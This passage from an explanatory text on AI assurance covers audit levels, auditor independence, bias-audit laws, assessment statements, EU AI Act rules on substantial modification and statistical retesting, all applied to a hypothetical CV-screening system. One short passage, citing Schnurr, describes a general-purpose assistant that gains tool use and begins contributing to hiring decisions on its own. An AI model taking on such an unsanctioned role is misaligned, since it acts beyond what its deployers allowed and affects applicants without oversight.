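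Two assessors can reach the same favourable conclusion after very different amounts of work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference. They apply to audits of the companies that develop the most capable models, and each level includes the access auditors have at the level below.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor can conclude | What she can miss |
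|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an API, with safety filters on and off; the company's written statements | She found no glaring fault in the system she examined | Gaps between documents and practice; anything hidden on purpose |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of training logs, incident records, interviews across departments | The company's own tests can be reproduced, and it followed its procedures in the areas she sampled | Problems elsewhere; undisclosed systems; sophisticated fraud |
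| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data; any decision or process she wants to examine | She knows of every major training run and deployment | Deception that compromises the monitoring or the hardware supply |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, inspections at short notice, several independent teams | The company complies, even if it is assumed to be trying to cheat | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

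Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the two highest levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately and thought the two highest levels might become feasible during 2027 if serious investment began soon. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate or audit AI. The levels are a proposal, and no study has shown that audits at higher levels find more faults.

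They also warn auditors against "abstraction errors", such as drawing conclusions about a whole company from a test of one component. The reasoning behind a conformity layer is similar, but they apply theirs to a single company. The CV system involves five companies, and the assessor will know some of them much better than others. An AAL-2 audit of the model firm might show that the firm followed its release procedure, but it would provide no evidence about the integrator's instructions or the recruiters.

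Giving the CV system a single level would hide these differences. The assessor could instead record her access to each party:

| Party | Access | What she took on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Integrator | Six weeks with the code, logs and staff | That the logs are complete |
| Filter firm | Test access and two interviews | The firm's list of recent changes |
| Database firm | A dated copy of the database | How the firm decides what to leave out |
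| Model firm | The API and its standard documentation | Which release answered each request; deletion of CVs within 30 days |
| Employer | Three days watching 12 recruiters | That those days were typical |

How much each gap matters depends on the requirement. The assessor can measure the 3-point gap on the assembled system, so she can test that promise without seeing the model's internals. But test applications can't establish whether the model firm deletes CVs within 30 days, and six weeks at the integrator's offices won't help much either.

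### A prototype for independent assurance

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, worked on ordinary organisations instead of frontier developers. They noticed that most existing methods examine either how a company builds its system or how the system performs, and that few come with evidence that anyone can use them. Their prototype covers both subjects, from the decision to build a system to its monitoring in use. It has four parts:

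- a matrix of who is responsible for what at each stage
- interview questions for each group, including users and people affected by the system
- a "maturity matrix", which compares the process and its results with good practice
- a template for a report with recommendations.

Kim and colleagues tried the prototype on two real systems: one that tags business documents in a large private company and one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts in assurance, auditing or governance. They report early evidence that the method is sound, works in different organisations and finds problems specific to each system. The trials also indicated that assessors need flexibility and that the timing of an assessment matters.

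This evidence is encouraging but limited. The researchers applied their own method, so the trials can't show that other assessors would reach the same findings, and the six interviews mostly show what experts think of the method. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that larger and longer studies are needed. They also don't try to show that a better process causes better results.

The method seems to suit a system with several suppliers. Separate interviews with the integrator and the employer could expose duties that each has left to the other, such as the quarterly comparison. Interviews with applicants might reveal that the phone app prompts them to mention their children.

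Kim and colleagues use "third party" more loosely than ISO/IEC do. They mean people outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, who could work in another department of the same company. They also want assurance to be constructive, with assessors helping to reduce risks throughout the project. That may well produce better systems, but it can weaken the final finding, because an assessor who advised the integrator on rewording its instructions would later judge her own advice. The integrator could avoid this by having one person advise and another assess.

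### Who chooses and pays the assessor

An assessor's formal independence may matter little if the company under assessment can replace a strict assessor with a lenient one. The best evidence comes from pollution audits. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions.

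For about half the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. A second team repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new arrangement were about 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it wasn't, and the factories they audited then reduced their emissions by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

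The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment alone would achieve. An auditor is also easier to check when a second team can measure the same chimney. Some AI requirements can be checked in a similar way. For example, a second assessor can repeat a test with paired CVs and compare the results. If 100 providers each paid €30,000 into a pool for their assessments, a 10% surcharge would pay for ten full repeats, and no assessor would know in advance whose work would be repeated. But two careful, honest assessors might disagree on a judgement such as whether recruiters can oversee the system effectively.

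New York City requires bias audits for some automated hiring tools, but enforcement is weak. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, forbids employers to use these tools unless an independent auditor has examined them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary that includes the ratios between different groups' selection rates. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool can't fail the audit, however large the difference between groups.

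In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues report that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and each employer largely decides for itself whether its tool does. If an employer's website has no report, an outsider can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, thinks its tool is exempt or is ignoring the law.

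The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in a December 2025 audit. The responsible city department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Having few complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because applicants rejected by software may not know that the employer used it.

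### Should independent assessment be compulsory?

A rejected applicant can't inspect the CV system or take her application to a competitor's product, and the integrator may find it cheaper not to look for bias. These are good reasons to require an outside check. In *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (2024), the US government agency NTIA found strong arguments for mandatory audits of AI systems that pose a high risk to safety or rights. It conceded that the audit profession was not yet mature enough to audit all such systems, but expected audit requirements to speed up the profession's development.

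A €60,000 assessment of the CV system would cost 30 cents per application for an employer that receives 200,000 applications a year, but €200 per application for a company that built its own tool to handle 300. A vendor can spread the cost over many customers, so requiring a separate assessment of every system would favour large vendors. Regulators could limit the outside assessment to the few requirements that matter most to applicants, such as passing the test with paired CVs, and leave the rest to internal control. This limited assessment would cost far less than a frontier audit.

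**Expertise.** The shortage of notified bodies shows how long it takes to build capacity. Even qualified auditors can lack criteria to audit against. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, describes the independent audits that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of very large online platforms. The auditors could assess procedures, such as whether a platform had documented its systems, but they largely lacked criteria for the behaviour of the algorithms, so each audit firm had to develop its own. If recruitment audits became compulsory now, one assessor might accept a ratio of 0.8 and another insist on 0.9. Brown's company, BABL AI, audits algorithms and would gain from wider use of audits, but here he is describing a weakness in his own profession.

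A lenient assessment can be worse than none if it leads people to stop looking for problems. Suppose 20 of 100 hiring systems do not perform as promised, and the other 80 all pass assessment. An assessor who catches 18 of the 20 faulty systems gives 82 favourable statements, of which two are wrong. An assessor who catches only four gives 96, of which 16 (17%) are wrong. Buyers who rely on the lenient assessor face nearly the same risk as they would without any assessment, but they may stop running their own tests.

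The evidence supports compulsory independent checks for systems like this one, as long as the requirements include thresholds and the provider doesn't control the choice of assessor. The New York law suggests that without those conditions employers may produce few reports, and the Gujarat experiment suggests that the reports may be wrong. NTIA adds that independent audits don't replace inspections by regulators, who can compel a company to open its records.

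### Wording the statement

Accountants have a mature standard, ISAE 3000, for independent opinions on matters other than past financial results, and Brown recommends it for AI. Under it, the assessor judges a claim against criteria that must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The 3-point promise is specific enough for her to judge this way.

ISAE 3000 distinguishes two levels of assurance. With reasonable assurance, the assessor gives a positive opinion, such as "The system meets the 3-point limit." With limited assurance, she reports only that nothing came to her attention to suggest otherwise. The value of that statement depends heavily on how thoroughly she tested. After testing 50 pairs of CVs, she could truthfully write that she had found no sign of a gap above 3 points, even though such a small sample could easily miss one.

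The standard also allows the integrator to measure the gap and have the assessor check the result, or the assessor to measure it herself. The statement should make clear which happened, because a reader will probably assume that the assessor ran the tests.

Suppose the CV system now has a new filter and revised instructions. The integrator has also dealt with the scanned CVs, for which the gap was 3.9 points, by sending them to a recruiter without a score. An independent assessor tests this version and finds a gap of 1 point in 5,000 pairs of CVs and 12 forbidden mentions in 12,000 applications. She could write:

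| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Object | The CV-screening system as used by the supermarket chain for shop, warehouse and office jobs, up to the recommendation |
| Version | Model release of 3 March, filter 4.3, file converter 2.8, instructions revision 18, skills database of 2 November, cut-off score of 70 |
| Requirements | When CVs differ only in signs of the applicant's sex, recommendation rates for men and women differ by no more than 3 points; forbidden mentions reach a recruiter in no more than 0.2% of applications |
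| Evidence | The assessor's own tests in November 2026: 5,000 pairs of CVs and 12,000 random applications from the past year |
| Exclusions | Scanned CVs, CVs in other languages, recruiters' decisions, differences between real male and female applicants, deletion of CVs by the model firm |
| Confidence | Reasonable assurance on both requirements; 95% upper limits of 2.7 points and 0.16% |
| Expiry | 31 May 2027, or earlier if a listed version or setting changes |

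The assessor should also state who chose and paid her. She has to make sure the exclusions don't remove the difficult part of the job. Excluding scanned CVs is acceptable only because the software now sends them to a recruiter. If it still scored them, the statement would be accurate but would leave out applicants the system treated worse than the promise allows.

The finding wouldn't support the shorter statement that the integrator's marketing department might prefer, "Independently certified: our hiring AI is fair and complies with the EU AI Act." The assessor tested two requirements, and a system could meet both and still be unfair, for example by rejecting qualified people because of their age or ethnic origin. Both requirements come from a contract, so meeting them doesn't establish compliance with the Act, which the integrator itself declares under internal control. The statement also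 omits the version and the expiry date, so another employer could read it in 2028 and think it applied to a system with a different model and a cut-off score of 50.

"Our system passed an independent bias test with a gap of only 1 point" is harder to object to because it is true, but a reader might think that the supermarket chain hires men and women at nearly equal rates. The test covered only otherwise identical CVs, not recruiters' decisions. The assessor can reduce the risk of this misreading by writing a short version of the finding herself and requiring the integrator, in her contract, to use it in advertising: "In November 2026, this version recommended men and women with otherwise identical CVs at rates within 3 percentage points. Recruiters' decisions were not tested."

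## Keeping the finding valid when a component changes

The assessor's statement about the CV system expires early if a listed version or setting changes. One of the listed versions is the skills database of 2 November, and the database firm updates the entries every week. On a literal reading, the statement expired on 9 November, perhaps before the assessor had signed it.

The wording is strict because the assessor tested one configuration, and her results depend on all of it. A new model release, an edited instruction or new data could each change who gets an interview. So could a new filter, a tool such as web search, recruiters without the usual training, or a new purpose such as internal promotions. But a finding that ends every week is useless to the employer, so the companies need to agree which changes keep it valid, which require repeating some of the tests, and which end it.

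### Substantial modification

The AI Act has a rule of this kind for high-risk systems. Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", even if only the current deployer will go on using the system. A modification is substantial if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

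It is not entirely clear how much has to change for a modification to count as substantial. The definition covers changes that affect compliance, while the European Commission's *Recital 128* mentions changes that "may affect" it, such as a new operating system or software architecture. On the narrower reading, the integrator could replace the model, repeat its tests and conclude that the change was not substantial because the system still passed. On the broader reading, a possible effect on compliance would be enough to require a new assessment. The integrator should run much the same tests either way, but on the broader reading it would also have to repeat the formal procedure.

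For systems that continue to learn in use, Article 43(4) exempts changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined at the initial assessment and described in the technical documentation. The CV system doesn't learn from applicants, so this exception doesn't help the integrator, but the definition of a substantial modification excludes planned changes of any kind. "We may replace the model" would hardly be a sufficient plan, because it would exempt almost any upgrade. A more convincing plan would state that the integrator will consider only newer releases from the same firm, repeat both tests on each one, and adopt it only if the gap stays within 3 points and forbidden mentions within 0.2%.

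If the employer makes the substantial modification, it becomes the provider. A supermarket chain with no AI engineers would then have to carry out the internal control procedure itself. The integrator would have to help, and according to the AI Act Service Desk, since July 2026 that help expressly includes technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing, where these are relevant.

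### Hard cases

A hiring tool much like the CV system appears in a report for the think tank CERRE by Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*. A retailer buys a system that its vendor has assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department starts to use it for promotions, feeds it employees' performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. If the initial assessment didn't anticipate these changes, Schnurr thinks they are likely to be a substantial modification. Four smaller changes are harder to classify:

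| Change | Reason to call it substantial | Reason not to |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies | It affects more people, in jobs the vendor never tested | The purpose is still recruitment |
| HR retrains it on the latest 12 months of applications | Accuracy may shift between groups | The data are of the same kind as before |
| HR adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off | Different people reach the shortlist | The vendor's own settings page allows it |
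| The vendor installs a newer foundation model | Accuracy changes significantly | The vendor may have planned such upgrades |

Whether a finding stays valid after a change depends largely on what the first assessment covered, and Schnurr points out that this gives vendors a strategic choice. If the integrator tests the CV system at every cut-off from 50 to 80, employers can choose any of them. Testing only 70 saves the integrator money, but a recruiter who later lowers the cut-off might make her employer a provider.

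The Act has separate thresholds for becoming a model's provider and for needing a new assessment of a system, and fine-tuning can cross the second without crossing the first. As explained earlier, training the model further on 50,000 old hiring decisions wouldn't make the integrator the model's provider. But Schnurr lists fine-tuning on different data among the changes that may alter a system's risks, so the integrator might still need a new assessment of the CV system.

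Changing one product can cause problems in another. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first vendor releases a planned update that makes the estimates more accurate for elderly patients. Considered alone, the update is probably not a substantial modification. But the alarm system's vendor tested it with the old estimates, so even though that system hasn't changed, it may now miss patients who are getting worse.

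An AI agent may even acquire a new purpose that nobody chose. In another of Schnurr's cases, a company gives all its staff a general-purpose assistant, and some HR employees use it to summarise CVs and compare candidates. It is already unclear whether this makes the company the provider of a high-risk system. The assistant's maker then adds planning and the ability to use other software, and the assistant starts contributing to hiring on its own. There is no earlier conformity assessment to compare the changed assistant with. Schnurr considers the Act's rule on changes of purpose poorly suited to a purpose that emerges from a system's own behaviour. A cautious employer could deny the assistant access to applicants' files.

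*Article 96* requires the European Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification, but the Commission had not published them by June 2026. Schnurr recommends listing changes that do and do not count, as EU guidance on software in medical devices does. He also wants the rule to exclude routine updates, so that providers aren't afraid to improve their systems. That concern is reasonable, though software companies would benefit from a lenient rule, and some gave support or input to his project.

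### Agreeing on a rule in advance

The legal test determines when the whole procedure starts again. The companies need a more detailed rule, because a change that isn't legally substantial can still break the 3-point promise. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* recommends that providers define and document such a rule in advance, and that standards separate what a provider can monitor continuously from what needs periodic tests or a formal reassessment. Without a rule, the integrator would already want to install an update by the time it decided whether the update matters.

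| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New job titles in the skills database | An automatic check on 500 stored CVs, with a recruiter looking at large changes in score |
| Edited instructions | The tests for the gap and for forbidden mentions, however small the edit |
| New filter version | The test for forbidden mentions, and a count of the men and women whose results the filter blocks |
| Cut-off lowered from 70 to 65 | The calculation of the gap, from stored scores |
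| New model release | Both tests, a test of accuracy, and runs at busy times |
| Recruiters without the usual training | Nothing in the statement, which excludes recruiters' decisions, but the employer should repeat its own test of them |
| Web search added | Everything, with a new description of the system |
| Use for internal promotions | Everything, because the finding doesn't cover this purpose |

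Schnurr explains that the Commission's "Blue Guide" to EU product rules doesn't require a manufacturer to repeat tests on aspects that a change doesn't affect, even if the change is a substantial modification. But it can be hard to tell which aspects those are. A new filter could block more women's results than men's, even though it seems unrelated to the gap between men and women, so the table includes the count.

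The integrator should compare each new version with the one the assessor tested, not with the previous version. Suppose the rule allows accuracy to drop by up to 1 point from the previous version, and six updates in a row each lower it by 0.7 points. Every update passes, but accuracy falls from 94% to 89.8%. Schnurr suggests that the Commission consider a periodic check on whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification, although he notes that this would add to companies' work.

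#### Notice from suppliers

The rule is of little use if the integrator doesn't hear about changes. Schnurr finds that the Act contains little on how companies in the chain should notify one another. Even a company that modifies someone else's system doesn't appear to have to tell the original provider. The integrator therefore has to require notice in its contracts. It could ask the model firm for dated releases that stay fixed, 90 days' warning before the firm withdraws one, and a period when the old and new releases are both available. The filter firm should also give notice when it changes a model it rents from someone else. To detect unannounced changes, the integrator can compare new answers with saved ones, as described earlier.

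While both releases are available, the integrator can run the new one in the background on live applications to see how it handles real CVs. Applicants still get their scores from the assessed version, but the integrator has to pay for two models at once. Sending 5% of applicants to the new release instead would be cheaper, but those people would get scores from an unassessed version. Schnurr notes that regulators might treat such a trial as deployment of the modified system, which could require a new conformity assessment first.

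#### When a supplier withdraws a version

A model firm with thousands of customers may offer only 30 days' notice. If a full retest takes six weeks, the integrator has no assessed model for 12 days, during which about 6,600 people apply. It could keep ready a second model that the assessor has already tested, but this would add to the cost of every assessment. Recruiters could instead read every CV without a score, but they would have about three times as many to read as usual. For many jobs, the simplest option might be to make applicants wait 12 days longer.

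The companies should choose one of these options before they need it and include it in the system description. Otherwise the integrator will probably switch to the new release on the last day and finish the tests afterwards.

### A retest on 3,000 CVs

Suppose a panel of managers has judged 3,000 CVs, and the assessed system agreed with the panel on 94% of them. The companies have agreed that the lower end of the 95% interval for accuracy must be at least 91%. The model firm then announces a new release, and with it the system agrees with the panel on 93% of the same CVs.

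One way to judge the difference is to treat the two results as if they came from separate samples. The average accuracy is 93.5%, so the test statistic is

z = (0.94 − 0.93) / √(2 × 0.935 × 0.065 / 3,000) ≈ 1.6.

If the two releases were equally accurate, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 12% of the time. The integrator could reasonably report that it had found no clear change.

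But both releases scored the same CVs, so the integrator can compare them case by case:

| | New release right | New release wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old release right | 2,760 | 60 |
| Old release wrong | 30 | 150 |

The 2,910 CVs on which both releases were right or both were wrong don't help to tell them apart. If the releases were equally accurate, the other 90 should split about evenly. Instead, 60 are newly wrong and 30 newly right, which gives

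z = (60 − 30) / √(60 + 30) ≈ 3.2.

By McNemar's test, chance would produce a split at least this uneven only about 0.2% of the time, so the new release is almost certainly less accurate on CVs of this kind. The first calculation did not detect the change because it allowed for one release having been given harder CVs than the other, which can't happen when both are tested on the same CVs.

A language model's answers vary from run to run, so some CVs would also get different answers if the integrator ran the old release twice. That variation should turn right answers into wrong ones about as often as the reverse, so it doesn't explain a split of 60 to 30.

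The drop in accuracy is real but fairly small, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 1.6 points, or about 800 to 3,200 more wrong decisions a year. The system still meets the requirement, because the lower end of the interval for its accuracy is about 92%. The rule should also state in advance whether the integrator may install a release that is less accurate but still meets the requirement.

Before deciding, someone should look at the 60 newly wrong CVs. Suppose 300 of the 3,000 CVs mention a career break, including 36 of the newly wrong ones but only three of the 30 newly right ones. Accuracy for these applicants has then fallen by 33 in 300, or 11 points, while accuracy for everyone else has risen slightly. The overall drop of 1 point would not show this. If the integrator compared dozens of groups, it should repeat the comparison on fresh CVs, since one group may look bad by chance.

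The case-by-case method requires both releases to score the same CVs. If the old release is still available, these can be new CVs. Using new CVs also keeps the integrator from tuning its system to the original 3,000.

### Monitoring between assessments

The integrator has to catch some problems before the next retest. *Article 72* of the AI Act requires providers to monitor a system's performance throughout its lifetime and, where relevant, its interaction with other AI systems. The European Commission has to publish a template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the high-risk obligations start for recruitment.

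#### Logs that identify the component

For each application, the log should record the time, the score, the cut-off, the date of the database, any outside tool the system used, and the versions of the model, filter and instructions. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* proposes similar records, with protection against tampering for functions that affect safety.

Suppose the filter suddenly blocks almost twice as many results as usual. The log shows that the integrator installed a new model release and a new filter in the same week. It can then rerun 10,000 applications with each combination and count the blocked results:

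| | Old filter | New filter |
|---|---|---|
| Old model release | 200 | 210 |
| New model release | 220 | 390 |

Each update makes little difference alone, but together they cause the problem, perhaps because the new model uses phrases that the new filter mistakes for comments about family. Neither supplier could have discovered this by testing its new part with the other's old one. The integrator could have avoided the puzzle by installing one update at a time.

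Deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. An applicant who complains in July about a December decision may find that the employer has deleted the log. Keeping everything longer would mean storing more personal data, but the integrator could keep the version numbers and scores without the CVs.

#### Reports and serious incidents

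Article 26 requires an employer to tell the integrator and the authority without undue delay, and to stop using the system, if it has reason to believe the system may present a risk even when recruiters follow the instructions. The integrator should pass reports to the supplier concerned, and the supplier should warn its other customers. A fault that one employer finds in the filter may affect hundreds of products, but the filter firm might prefer to fix it quietly unless its contracts require a warning.

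Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, providers must report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where the incident occurred. These include breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, according to the definition in Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, so unlawful discrimination by the CV system might count. Providers usually have 15 days to report, but only 10 or two days in some graver cases, according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025).

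Freshfields also says that, before informing the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause. A well-meaning integrator that discovers a serious bias could break this rule unknowingly by restoring the old instructions right away. It is safer to stop the system, save the settings and logs, report the incident and then make the repair. The integrator can't save a rented model, so it should also ask the model firm to keep that release available.

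#### Suspending the attestation

If a notified body finds that a system it has certified no longer meets the requirements, it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces this rule and the maximum validity of a certificate, which is four years for the uses listed in Annex III and five for AI in regulated products. Because a system's model may change several times a year, certificates that last this long depend heavily on someone reporting the changes.

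The CV system goes through internal control and has no such certificate. The independent assessor can restrict, suspend or withdraw her own statement only if her contract with the integrator allows it. She might restrict the statement to shop and office jobs if a fault affects only warehouse applicants, suspend it while the integrator investigates, and withdraw it if the integrator concealed a change. Employers that rely on the statement also need to know if she takes any of these steps, for example through a public page that shows the statement's current status.

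Suspending a statement doesn't switch off the software or correct past decisions. If a bad update arrived on 9 November and the integrator noticed on 7 December, the system scored about 15,000 applications in between. Recruiters could use the log to find the people it rejected and reread their CVs while the jobs are still open.

### Good applicants whom nobody misses

Monitoring works best for errors that somebody notices. Recruiters may report an unsuitable candidate the system recommended, but nobody at the company meets a suitable candidate it rejected, and that candidate may not suspect the software.

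Suppose an update raises the number of suitable people the system rejects from 6,000 a year to 9,000. The employer's usual figures may look as good as before, because they measure only the performance of the people it hired. Complaints may not increase either.

The recruiters' random check of one in ten rejected CVs could reveal the change. If they recognise every suitable applicant, they will find about 75 a month instead of 50, a rise too large to be likely by chance. They should read these CVs without seeing the scores, since a low score may persuade them that the system was right. Even then, the check can't reveal mistakes that recruiters and the system share. If both undervalue people with career breaks, the count could stay at 50 while they reject more good applicants.

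To learn more, the employer could interview some rejected applicants at random, without telling the interviewers which candidates the system had recommended. But with 200 interviews in each period, the employer would find only about eight suitable people before the update and 12 after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For an 80% chance of detecting the change, the employer would need nearly 2,000 interviews before the update and as many after it.
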